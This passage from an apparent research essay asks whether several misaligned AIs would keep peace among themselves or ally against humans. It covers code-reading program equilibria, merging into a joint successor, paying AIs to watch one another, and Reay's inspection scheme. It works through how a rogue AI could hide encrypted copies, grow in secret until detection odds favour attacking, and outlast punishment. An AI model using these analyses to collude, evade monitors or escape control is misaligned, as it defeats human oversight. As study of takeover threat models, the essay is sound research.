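Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. Every player submits the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and the harshest punishment the others can inflict on each possible deviator. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out the punishment listed for that player. As in the folk theorem for repeated games, such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. For humans facing AIs that could wipe them out, that lowest payoff might be zero.

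The theorem therefore permits both agreements that rob humans and agreements that protect them. Suppose two AIs each own 45% of all resources, humans own 10%, and a conflict between the AIs would leave each with 40%. Both AIs could submit a program that respects everyone's property and attacks any AI whose code differs. Neither would then rob humans, because doing so would leave it with 40% instead of 45%. But they could also submit a program that respects only AI property and splits the humans' share, which would give each of them 50%. Both arrangements are equilibria, but both AIs prefer the one that robs humans, so they will presumably choose it if they can discuss the matter.

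If AIs can read each other's code, an existing law could also be harder to overthrow. If a hundred AIs were already running the program that protects humans, an AI that wanted to overthrow the law would have to change its own code before it had any allies, and the other 99 would see the change. Being able to inspect each other strengthens whichever agreement is already in place, unless the AIs can all renegotiate at once.

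The method requires each player to verify that it is reading the other's real program and that this program controls what the other will do. Tennenholtz's shared computer works out the moves but need not have the power to carry them out, so an AI could submit the matching program and then ignore its output. Humans could submit a program too, but it would not bind their governments or armies.

Even one extra space in the code ends the cooperation. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looked for programs whose cooperation is less easily disrupted. A harder problem is that today's AI systems consist mostly of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read as a list of rules. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares AIs that read each other's code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs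 could redesign themselves to be easier to verify. They admit this may seem like a lot of trouble, but think the benefits could be enormous if it let AIs make deals that nobody would break.

### A joint successor

AIs that cannot read one another's minds might still build a new AI together. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each knowing things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their owners must then keep making sure that the managers serve them. Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and property.

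The two partners would need to inspect the successor only while building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI may have hidden something, whereas both partners can watch every part of the new one being added.

Clippy and Toothy would still have to agree on the successor's goals. Suppose a tonne of material makes 100,000 paperclips or 50,000 toothbrushes, and the successor values one of each equally. It would make only paperclips, and Toothy would get nothing from the merger. If it valued a toothbrush at slightly more than two paperclips, it would make only toothbrushes. Clippy and Toothy might do better to have it spend half its resources on each product. They would also have to make the handover safe, since whichever AI transferred its factories last could keep them and attack. They could transfer everything in small stages, or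 design the successor to serve only the partner that had kept its word.

AIs that can change their own goals could also all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that they have done so. Dai pointed out that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

Dai later used the idea to answer Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AIs can merge, they do not need law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same law that protects humans. Trying to preserve human legal institutions for their sake would then probably be futile. Dai also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that humans do not control, because humans could then undo the bargain. The AIs safest for humans might therefore miss out on the cooperation that makes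 the others powerful.

Humans could not just join the merger. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people invited to help design a successor could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. This seems right for people without help, so they would have to rely on AI advisers, whose honesty they also could not check.

Merging assumes that an AI's goals are definite enough to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* doubts this, because AIs seem increasingly unlikely to contain an explicit formula for what they value. If they don't, suggesting that they could merge their goals is not much more useful than suggesting that humans could merge theirs.

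### Bargaining faster than humans can

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, finds these methods plausible but thinks AIs could ally against humans without them. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), he responds to people who hope humans could reward misaligned AIs, those whose goals conflict with ours, for betraying one another. Such AIs have no loyalty to each other, but Ruthenis thinks these people ignore how much faster the AIs could negotiate with each other than with humans.

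He imagines a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and that nation considers it sincerely. But the two nations meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe, and they share enough history to understand each other's hints. Before it next meets the tribe, the first nation uses the offer to gain an advantage in some other negotiation. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable. Once the rival knows about the scheme, it can make a counter-offer the tribe can't match. The two nations end up exploiting the tribe together, although neither feels any loyalty to the other.

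In this story, unlike in the city of mice, the weaker party owns something the stronger ones want and can offer them a useful service. It loses because it is absent when the others make their bargain. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's hope that the value of trade will keep humans safe. Humans could have goods worth buying and still lose them if AIs exchanged thousands of proposals in the time it took people to read one.

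The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier drawn a similar lesson from European colonialism, in a comment under Dai's post. European powers were constantly at war with one another, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagined a follower of Hanson in a Native American tribe advising it to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that protected European states from one another. He thought this advice would have been disastrous.

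He returned to the comparison in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, a discussion of an essay by Hanson, and considered how alliances might change over time. A group of AIs could join with humans to defeat another AI, but the winners would then have to decide whom to exclude next. As AIs grew stronger, humans would eventually become a burden to whichever side they were on, partly because an AI could fight a war more freely if it did not have to avoid harming them.

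In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a commenter replying to Ruthenis disputes the claim that colonisers cooperated. The commenter says that colonising powers mostly raced and fought each other, and that native peoples took different sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of the allies they chose. The correction is fair, but it offers humans little comfort, because even the Cherokee did not keep their property. In the 1830s the United States forced most of them off their land in the south-east.

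Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, cautioned that he was not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. An important difference is that Europeans arrived with their own ships, weapons and supplies, whereas humans build AIs and at first control the chips and electricity they run on. A commenter on *Why not wait on AI risk?* made a similar objection to a comparison with horses, since horses did not create humans and humans did not start out serving horses.

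Kokotajlo replied with an imaginary Atlantis, an ancient farming empire ringed by cliffs that no army can climb. From 1500, its people admit Europeans as traders, servants and craftsmen, on Atlantean terms. The Atlanteans may use European technology, but their religion forbids them to learn how it works. Kokotajlo includes this ban because humans, unlike most colonised peoples, could not catch up with AIs by studying their methods. By 1800, Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in charge. The example suggests that initial control helps humans only if they use it before they come to depend on AIs for everything.

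### Paying AIs to watch one another

Humans could use their early control over AIs to make them watch one another. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work for long. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start in rival factions, and the children pay informers from a chest of treasure. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest.

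Oversight also needs a monitor smart enough to detect deception by the AIs it watches, but not so smart that humans have to worry about the monitor itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the temptation to collude to be strongest if humans use AIs to help build a superintelligence that shares human goals, because once it exists, the other AIs will never have another chance to control the universe. Humans would be asking AIs that don't care about them to give humans permanent control in return for very little.

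The chest illustrates a problem with any reward that the recipients could simply seize. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that humans pay an early AI for helping to make later AIs safe, by donating to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable enough for humans to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Because the AI gets paid only if humans stay in control, the delay suits an AI that cannot take over itself and does not expect to benefit if another AI does. The deal would not restrain an AI that could seize the whole chest today. Humans therefore have some leverage, but mainly over AIs that are still too weak to need deterring.

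Another way to prevent collusion is to limit what AIs remember. A commenter replying to Ruthenis pointed out that many software services handle one request and then erase everything about it. Such an AI could hardly keep up a conspiracy, because it might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, a building's stability, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. But this precaution rules out some of the most useful AIs, the agents that work on long projects and have to keep notes and exchange messages.

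### AIs that care about humans

Humans may not need leverage of their own if some powerful AIs care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention the limited laws that protect pets and ecosystems. Pets can't punish anyone for breaking these laws, which exist because enough people value animals and can enforce their wishes on everyone else. A few AIs that were friendly to humans could protect them in the same way.

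*The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several powerful AIs is likely to be safer than a world with one. It considers AIs that each have a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If those chances were independent, ten AIs would include at least one friendly one about 65% of the time. But the chances may be far from independent. Kokotajlo points out that the AIs might all be copies of one model, or have very similar designs and training, in which case their values could all be wrong in the same way.

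Reay's account of the punishing group suggests that friendly AIs could extend the terms they offer Clippy to every AI and make safety for humans a condition of membership. An AI that harmed humans would then lose the group's protection and become its target. As a milder sanction, the friendly AIs will not vote for Clippy if humans ask all the AIs to vote on which of them may grow far more powerful than the rest.

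A minority of friendly AIs might be enough to deter the others from robbing humans. Suppose three of ten equally powerful AIs will fight to protect humans, and the other seven are considering robbing them. If humans own 10% of everything, each AI owns 9%. Each of the seven would gain another 1.4% of everything if the robbery succeeded, but lose all it owns if the robbery failed. The robbery is therefore a bad bet if the friendly AIs have at least a 14% chance of defeating it. If the seven would also seize the friendly AIs' property after winning, they would have more to gain, and the required chance rises to 37%.

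| Humans' share | Chance of defeat that deters the seven, if they rob only humans | The same, if they also rob the friendly AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 65% |
| 10% | 14% | 37% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 31% |

If humans owned nothing, the seven would leave the three friendly AIs alone only if they faced at least a 30% chance of defeat. If humans owned 1%, protecting them as well would require a 31% chance. A peace strong enough to protect the three friendly AIs could therefore be extended to humans by raising the chance of defeat only slightly, provided that those three treated an attack on humans as an attack on themselves.

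The other AIs could also lose little by sparing humans. Reay estimates that a tenth of the Milky Way would yield ten billion billion times as many paperclip years as the Earth's whole crust. Clippy would give up almost nothing in the long run by leaving the Earth alone, although the planet's materials might be useful early on for building its ships. If nobody objected, Clippy would still take the crust for the tiny gain. But if the group included friendly AIs, taking it could lose Clippy its share of the galaxy.

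Even so, humans would have to get the values of at least some powerful AIs right, a task Hanson thought mattered less than law, without making those AIs too weak to insist on anything. If Dai is right that AIs under human control make poor partners for a merger, the seven could merge into one stronger AI while the three friendly ones stayed separate. The friendly AIs' chance of defeating it might then fall below what deterrence requires.

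## Whether punishment reaches a defector in time

Reay's paperclip maximiser, Clippy, cooperates with nine equally powerful AIs if they would stop at least 90% of attempted grabs. The calculation takes that rate as given. To achieve it, the other AIs would have to notice an attempt, overpower the AI behind it and leave that AI too weak to try again. They would also have to stay able to do this for as long as the peace was supposed to last.

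### Finding and disabling a rogue AI

Reay admits that punishing a defector in time would be very difficult. In *Environments for killing AIs*, which describes the internet of 2013, he imagines AIs that have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves. If one breaks the agreement, the others join forces to "kill" it, meaning that they leave it unable to threaten them. They could cut off its computing power, delete its code and backups, or destroy its machines. They could also rewrite its code, or make it surrender by showing that they could do any of these things.

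The hunted AI could hide encrypted copies of itself across the internet and restore them later. Reay compares the problem to erasing a pirated film, where studios can find the first upload but not everyone who downloaded it. He thinks that even if governments tried to wipe every computer on Earth at once, a copy would survive on a forgotten disc, a hospital network with its own power supply or a gamer's memory stick.

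Reay thinks catching a rogue would be even harder than killing it. The other AIs could read its code, watch the data entering and leaving its machines, or look for abilities it should not have. But a smarter rogue could write code too convoluted for them to follow in time. If it ran on many machines, the others might not know how many or where.

His remedy is for the AIs to treat any member as a defector unless it can prove that it is open to full inspection at all times. Each AI would have to keep its code clear enough for an inspecting program, the Monitor, to understand. It could change that code and send messages only as fast as the Monitor could check them. It would also have to run mostly on computers that others could quickly switch off or disconnect. The group would then not need to catch a member cheating, because refusing inspection would itself count as defection and everyone would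 see it.

The rule does not help against an AI that nobody knows about. Reay would have another program, the Watcher, guard the machines that such an AI would need to grow. These are a small minority of all devices, because most lack the necessary processing power, storage and connections. He estimated that there were about a million, counting the network of each office or university campus as one machine. Suppose the group can watch 90% of these and use them all in an emergency. A rogue that secretly took over all the rest would have 100,000 machines against the group's 900,000. If the group could watch 99%, the rogue would have 10,000 against 990,000.

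Reay calls trust the major problem. Humans would have to give the Watcher wide control over their data and computers, and each AI would have to let the Monitor see its private encryption keys. An inspector clever enough to understand the other AIs might itself become impossible to stop.

A commenter under *Environments for killing AIs* objected that Reay had explained at length how a rogue could survive but had given no argument that killing one was possible. The commenter expected that a rogue that lost its access would find another way back online. Reay's definition of killing partly answers this, since a copy on a forgotten disc threatens nobody until it gets enough computing power. But if Clippy can hope to recover after a failed grab, it has less to lose by trying.

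Suppose a grab succeeds with probability F, and a failed grab leaves Clippy with an expected fraction r of everything. A grab is then worth F + (1 − F)r. If cooperating is worth a tenth of everything, Clippy cooperates as long as F is at most (0.1 − r)/(1 − r).

| What Clippy can expect after failing | Stopping rate needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| 2% of everything | 91.8% |
| 5% of everything | 94.7% |
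| 8% of everything | 97.8% |
| 10% of everything | 100% |

If the surviving copies had a one-in-fifty chance of eventually seizing everything, r would be 2%, and the group would have to do only slightly better than before. The commenter's objection therefore refutes Reay's argument only if a defeated AI can expect almost as much as one that keeps the peace.

Researchers have begun to test whether current AI systems could copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the abilities this would take, such as obtaining computing power without help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings. AISI tests each task separately, where possible with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. A model would probably need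 to be able to do all of these tasks to replicate on its own, and even then it might fail to combine them.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether AI agents could hack into other computers and copy themselves there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, but the targets were weakly defended machines the researchers had chosen for the agents. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought real companies would probably notice, because copying such large models creates a lot of network traffic.

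The problem may now be easier than Reay expected in one way, because a copy of a large model needs powerful chips to run, and the group could track those more easily than every home computer. But none of these tests set a model against other AIs trying to find its copies, so they provide little evidence about the stopping rate. More capable AIs should be better at finding copies as well as at hiding them.

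### One AI against nine

Finding a defector is not enough if it can win the fight that follows. Economists describe the odds with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning in terms of the forces on both sides. In the most common version, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) explain in *Economics of Conflict*, a force of size A beats a force of size B with probability

Aᵏ/(Aᵏ + Bᵏ).

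The exponent k determines how much a difference in size affects who wins. If k is close to 0, the two sides have almost equal chances, and if k is large, the bigger side nearly always wins. One AI fighting nine others of the same size that act together wins with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ).

| k | Chance of beating nine equals | Chance of beating 99 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
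| 2 | 1.2% | 0.01% |

Among ten AIs, each has a share of 10%, so a grab is a good bet for Clippy when k is 0.5 and a very bad one when k is 2. When k is 1, its chance of winning equals its share for any number of AIs. By the 1/n rule, a larger group needs a higher stopping rate, and the table shows when it would achieve one. When k is 2, an AI's share is about eight times its chance of winning in a group of ten and about 98 times in a group of a hundred. When k is 0.5, enlarging the group makes the grab more tempting.

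Whether Clippy prefers peace also depends on how much a war would destroy. When k is 1, the loss of any resources would be enough to make it prefer peace, but when k is 0.5, the war would have to destroy more than 60% of all resources.

Surprise could offset the group's numbers. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a contest function in which one side has an advantage even when the forces are equal. If a surprise attack would beat one equal opponent with probability a, it would beat nine with probability a/(a + (1 − a)9ᵏ). If k is 1, any advantage from surprise makes the grab worthwhile. An a of 0.6 raises the chance of success from 10% to 14%. If k is 2, Clippy would break even only if a were 0.9.

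These odds assume that the nine fight together. If every AI instead fought to win everything for itself, each of the ten would have a 10% chance of winning, whatever the value of k.

Economists have also argued that low values of k favour peace. Hirshleifer (1995) found in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy, in which people seize and defend resources without a ruler, can last only if fighting is not too decisive and everyone has enough income to survive. In the table, peace is instead safest when k is high, because the punishing group in Reay's game is much larger than the defector and a high k favours the larger side. A high k would help a majority of attackers just as much. With k at 2, six AIs that attacked the other four would win 69% of the time, although they own only 60% of the resources.

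Hirshleifer had earlier drawn attention to another kind of contest function, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. If each AI has one unit of force, the nine AIs opposing Clippy have eight more units than it does. Suppose this gives Clippy a 1.8% chance of winning. If all ten AIs then double in strength, the difference becomes sixteen and Clippy's chance falls to 0.03%. Growth that all the AIs share therefore makes a grab harder when the odds depend on the difference, but has no effect when they depend on the ratio.

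Nobody knows which version, or which value of k, would describe a fight between AIs. Size would probably matter a great deal in a long struggle over factories, chips and electricity, but it might matter very little if the attacker had found a software flaw that all nine opponents shared.

Deterrence also depends on what Clippy believes about the odds. If the group would stop 95% of grabs but Clippy thinks it would stop only 85%, Clippy will attack and probably lose. The political scientist James Fearon discusses such mistakes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The nine AIs would have the same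 problem. The best proof that they would stop 95% of grabs would be an account of how they watch for defectors, which Clippy could use to avoid detection.

### Growing in secret

Clippy could improve its odds by growing in secret before it attacks. In Reay's example, one AI's power grows by 20% a period while the others' power grows by 10%. At those rates, Clippy would match the other nine combined after just over 25 periods, and would then have an even chance of winning under either version of the contest function.

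Waiting for parity, and the even chance of winning that comes with it, is better for Clippy than keeping its 10% share only if it has more than a 20% chance of remaining undetected for that long. If the probability that the others catch and destroy Clippy is the same in each period, it must be below about 6% for waiting to be the better choice.

Clippy could also strike earlier or later. The table shows its overall chance of success with k at 2.

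| Period in which Clippy strikes | Chance of winning the fight | Overall chance if the risk of being caught is 5% a period | Overall chance if the risk is 7% a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 29% | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 49% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 70% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| 35 | 85% | 14.0% | 6.7% |

At a 5% risk, Clippy does best to wait until about period 30 to attack, when it is stronger than the rest. At 7%, no attack date gives it more than its share, so it cooperates. The threshold for cooperation is about 6.3% when k is 2 and about 7.5% when k is 1. It is just over 8% in the example where the odds depend on the difference in force, because Clippy becomes almost certain to win within a period of matching the rest in strength. The shape of the contest function therefore matters less here than for an immediate attack.

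However, Clippy may survive being caught. If the others discover it in period 20, it can still fight with a 29% chance of winning. When it can always fight on discovery, it loses nothing by waiting, and with k at 2 the others need about a 12% chance of catching it each period, roughly twice as much as before. Early detection is therefore far more useful than late detection. A group that reliably inspected its members every five periods would find Clippy while its chance of winning was still below 3%.

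A patient AI could also cheat more slowly. If Clippy grew by 15% a period instead of 20%, it would need about 49 periods to reach parity, and a 3.2% risk of detection per period would be enough to make waiting that long a bad bet. At 11%, it would need about 243 periods, and a 0.7% risk would be enough. The required risk falls almost in proportion to the extra growth, so slowing down helps Clippy only if it reduces the chance of detection by a larger proportion. It might do so if the others' measurements of growth could be off by two percentage points, because an extra percentage point of growth could then go unnoticed indefinitely. Clippy is patient enough to wait for centuries.

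### Why a rising AI cannot easily promise restraint

If the other AIs can see that Clippy is growing faster than they are, they have a reason to attack it first. Clippy could promise not to misuse its future strength, but it may be unable to convince them.

Fearon illustrates the difficulty with two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a face-to-face fight. Neither can trust the other to leave him alone, and dealing with each other for years would not help, because the victim could not retaliate.

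For example, suppose that whichever of two AIs attacks first has a 70% chance of winning all the resources, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of them by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 60% of the resources to either AI, so each needs at least that much to keep the peace, and no division can satisfy both. In general, peace is possible only if attacking first instead of second raises an AI's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined losses from war, as a share of the resources. Here it raises the chance by 40 percentage points, while the losses add up to 20% of the resources.

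Fearon thinks that an advantage in attacking first rarely causes wars by itself. European leaders believed strongly in this advantage in 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He finds it more plausible that such an advantage leaves fewer acceptable bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

He considers shifts in power more important. In his model, two sides divide something of value in each round. The rising side makes a demand, which the other must either accept or resist by going to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. If the rising side's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and p₂ in every later one, the declining side does better to attack immediately if

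d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

Here d is the discount factor and c is the damage a war would do to the declining side, in units of one round's value. With d at 0.9, the whole future is worth ten rounds. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from 20% to 60%, the left side of the inequality is 0.34 and the right side is 0.01c. The declining side therefore attacks unless a war would do it at least 34 rounds' worth of damage, which is more than three times everything it could win. If the chance rises only to 22%, the declining side has no reason to attack even if a war would do it no damage.

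The rising side can offer at most everything in the first round to prevent an attack. A promise to be generous later is worthless, because by then the other side will be too weak to enforce it. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders had this fear of Russia in 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

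Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that bring future bargaining power. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, arguing that humans could not rely on a bargain with AIs that were rapidly becoming stronger. AI abilities grow as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and could grow even faster if AIs improved themselves.

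Sudden jumps in one side's chance of winning are especially dangerous. In the example above, the rising side's chance could go from 20% to 60% without a war if the rise took eleven rounds and no round raised it by more than a ninth of its previous level. The rising side could then compensate the other side for each step as it happened.

Goldstein points out that some bargains would shift power. An AI that lets humans install an off-switch becomes weaker, so humans can demand more from it next time. Similarly, if humans allow an AI to improve itself a little, it can demand more from them later. He recommends limiting increases in AI capabilities, but he does not apply his model to AIs vastly stronger than humans, which would have as little reason to bargain with us as people have to bargain with ants.

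Patience makes this problem worse. Clippy discounts the future by only about a millionth a year, so one year's resources are worth about a millionth of its whole future. If its rivals are equally patient, giving them everything it has this year would not compensate them for even a slight permanent loss of power. In Fearon's model, the rivals should attack as soon as they see Clippy pulling ahead.

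Clippy may therefore be better off if it cannot pull ahead. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Reay's limit on self-improvement would work similarly. An AI that accepts the limit gives up a possible advantage, and inspection lets it prove this.

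Even when power is not shifting, a long future can make war more attractive, although it encourages cooperation in an ordinary repeated game. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse a game with two periods in which the loser of a war disappears. If both sides settle in the first period, they have to arm again in the second, whereas the winner of a war no longer has a rival to arm against. With k at 1 and both periods equally important, both sides prefer war if it would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. If the second period counts for only half as much as the first, they prefer war only if it would destroy less than a seventh.

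For Reay's AIs, the burden of guarding against one another corresponds to the weapons. The argument would be strong if the AIs had to share one planet forever. It is weaker if they are going to leave for different stars, because they would bear this burden only until they left, and almost all the resources they want lie beyond Earth.

### When punishment ends

An AI gives up less by keeping a long truce if it can later leave for the stars, but leaving also ends the truce, because the AI's rivals can no longer reach it. In a repeated game, a known last round can undo cooperation by backward induction. Reay's truce need not unravel this way, because the group can stop a grab while it is happening, even on the last day. But an AI that has begun to escape has less to lose if its grab fails.

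Suppose Clippy has launched ships that nobody can catch, and expects them to secure 5% of everything. If a grab on Earth failed, it would now lose only half of its share, so the others would have to stop 94.7% of attempts instead of 90% to deter it. Once its ships had secured its full tenth, it would have nothing to lose and would try to seize the rest, however small its chance of success. The AIs could reduce this danger by agreeing that none would leave until all could leave together. This agreement would not protect the humans who remained on Earth, unless an AI that cared about them also stayed or could still punish the others from a distance.

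Reay suggests changing what an AI wants, so that it would keep the agreement without being threatened. A newly discovered AI might add a condition to its goals requiring it to stay open to inspection until a certain number of years had passed or it had left the solar system. This would help before the AI escapes, when the Monitor might otherwise miss something, but it gives no protection after the AI leaves. A permanent change, such as the ban on harming humans that the friendly AIs might demand of Clippy, could last longer than the threat that made Clippy accept it.

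Clippy would also have to believe what the group promised in return. Reay discusses several reasons why it might not:

- The whole arrangement might be a trap for new AIs. The founders could reduce this fear by filming people at several sites as they started the system from published code, spreading the recordings widely, and later letting newcomers inspect machines at random.
- An AI that had read all of Clippy's code could predict its every move in later negotiations. Reay would therefore spread the Monitor's work over many machines whose locations were hard to trace, so that no single AI could spy on it.
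- The group might later make a deal with an AI that wanted fewer paperclips. It could instead promise Clippy a share that depended on the number of such deals. If it expected five, it might promise 5X/N, where N is the actual number, so that Clippy would get X if there were five deals and half of X if there were ten. The Monitor would have to check that nobody was creating fake rogues to increase N.
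- Humans might shut down the whole system before the group had paid. Reay thinks a predictable plan for how humans would make their final decision would let Clippy allow for this risk.

Clippy does not have to be certain that the group will keep its promise. If a deal would be worth 9% of everything to Clippy and it thinks the group is 70% likely to keep its word, the deal has an expected value of 6.3% of everything. Clippy should accept unless its chance of winning a fight is above 6.3%.

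Yudkowsky and Soares reject relying on such promises from AIs to humans. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on If Anyone Builds It, they consider a young AI that humans could still shut down, which promises to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to human happiness if humans let it become a superintelligence. They expect it to break this promise, because it would probably not value honesty for its own sake and humans could no longer punish it. They point to treaties that European powers broke once Native American tribes could no longer resist.

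They argue that even if an AI could bind itself, humans could not tell whether it had. They compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying makes sense only if the chance that it works is at least 80%. A clever salesman who sees that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones will bring out the broken ones. The buyer needs to learn to inspect cars, because more promises do not help.

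The inspection would have to establish the AI's present intentions and also predict its future behaviour. A weak AI might sincerely promise to help humans, then become far more intelligent and see no reason to keep the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to an adult who does not feel bound by a promise made at age four.

They do think that superintelligences could make binding agreements with one another. Their institute designed a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. This removes a weakness of Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. They do not expect real AIs to rely on formal proofs, but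 they use the example to show that an AI can have reason to keep a promise if its partner can predict whether it will.

For agreements between AIs, Reay's remedies are therefore compatible with this objection. Reay wants Clippy's rivals to inspect its code rather than take its word, and to forbid it to develop faster than the Monitor can understand. This would also help them check whether each new version would honour the agreement. Inspection would have to stay reliable through the last change Clippy made while the group could still punish it, because any later version could drop the promise without risk.

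Humans could not do this inspecting themselves, so they would again depend on AI advisers whose honesty they could not check.

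## Whether the punishing group holds together and carries out its threat

Even if nine AIs together could stop Clippy, Reay's paperclip maximiser, each of them would rather leave the fighting to the other eight. An AI that stays out avoids the losses of fighting and still keeps its tenth of the resources if the others win. If enough of them reason this way, Clippy faces far fewer than nine opponents.

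### The cost of joining the fight

Suppose fights between AIs follow the contest function Aᵏ/(Aᵏ + Bᵏ), with k = 2. Clippy then has a 1.2% chance of beating nine equal opponents and a 1.5% chance of beating eight. The ninth AI therefore improves its own chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points by joining, so it gains only if it loses less than about 0.3% of what it owns in the fight. The first few fighters make much more difference. The third, for example, cuts Clippy's chance from 20% to 10%. The table shows how many of the nine would fight if each considered only its own gains and losses.

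| Cost of fighting, as a share of a member's resources | Members that fight | Chance that they stop the grab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 9 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 6 | 97.3% |
| 5% | 3 | 90% |
| 15% | 2 | 80% |

A loss of 5% lowers the stopping rate to 90%, where attacking is as good for Clippy as cooperating. At a loss of 15%, Clippy attacks, even though the nine together could easily have beaten it.

The group could reward members who fight by dividing the defector's resources among them. If nine fighters share Clippy's tenth, each one's holdings grow by a ninth, so the ninth AI gains from joining as long as it loses less than about 11% of its resources in the fight. Even with a loss of 15%, six members would fight instead of two. The reward shrinks if the fighting wrecks Clippy's factories. The reward also gives members a motive to attack an AI that has done nothing wrong, since an innocent AI's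 resources are worth as much as a defector's.

Fear of being next also gives bystanders a reason to join. Suppose Clippy attacks its nine rivals one at a time, and each fights alone. Clippy takes what each defeated rival owned, so its chance of winning rises from 50% in the first fight to 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Its chance of beating all nine this way is about 30%, compared with 1.2% if they fight it together at the start. The bystanders therefore have a reason to want the first victim helped, but each would still prefer that another bystander do it.

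The group could punish members that stay out of the fight. When fighting costs 5% of a member's resources, a fine of about 5% is enough to make the ninth AI join. But collecting a fine from a powerful AI may require another fight, which members would again prefer to leave to others.

A conditional commitment, like those in Tennenholtz's programs and FairBot, avoids this regress. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds it plausible that advanced AIs could make such commitments credible. If each of the nine commits to fight only if the other eight do, then when one refuses, none of them fights and Clippy takes everything. Joining is then worthwhile even if a member loses most of what it owns by doing so.

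This arrangement fails if even one member cannot fight. If each of the nine members has a 98% chance of being able to fight, all nine can do so only 83% of the time, and the stopping rate falls to 82%. Clippy could also cripple or bribe one member before attacking the rest.

Conditional commitments also don't settle who gets what. The same essay distinguishes collective action problems, in which everyone wants the same result, from bargaining problems, in which the players disagree about which of several good results to aim for. The nine AIs all want Clippy stopped, but they may disagree about who takes the heaviest losses and who gets Clippy's tenth.

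### Coalitions that last

The members of a victorious group may turn on one another. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, studied this danger among rulers whose promises no court can enforce. In their model, each member has a known amount of power. A member proposes a smaller group, whose members then vote on the proposal. If those in favour hold more than half of all the power, they expel everyone outside the smaller group. Expelled members get nothing and cannot return. The remaining members may then expel others in the same way. When the expulsions stop, those who are left share the resources, for example in proportion to their power.

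To last, a coalition must be strong enough to defeat everyone outside it. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup is both able and willing to throw out the rest. A subgroup is willing to do so only if it would itself last.

A group of two members with slightly unequal power does not last, because the stronger has a majority and expels the weaker. A group of three with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stays together. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker foresees this and refuses to help expel the third.

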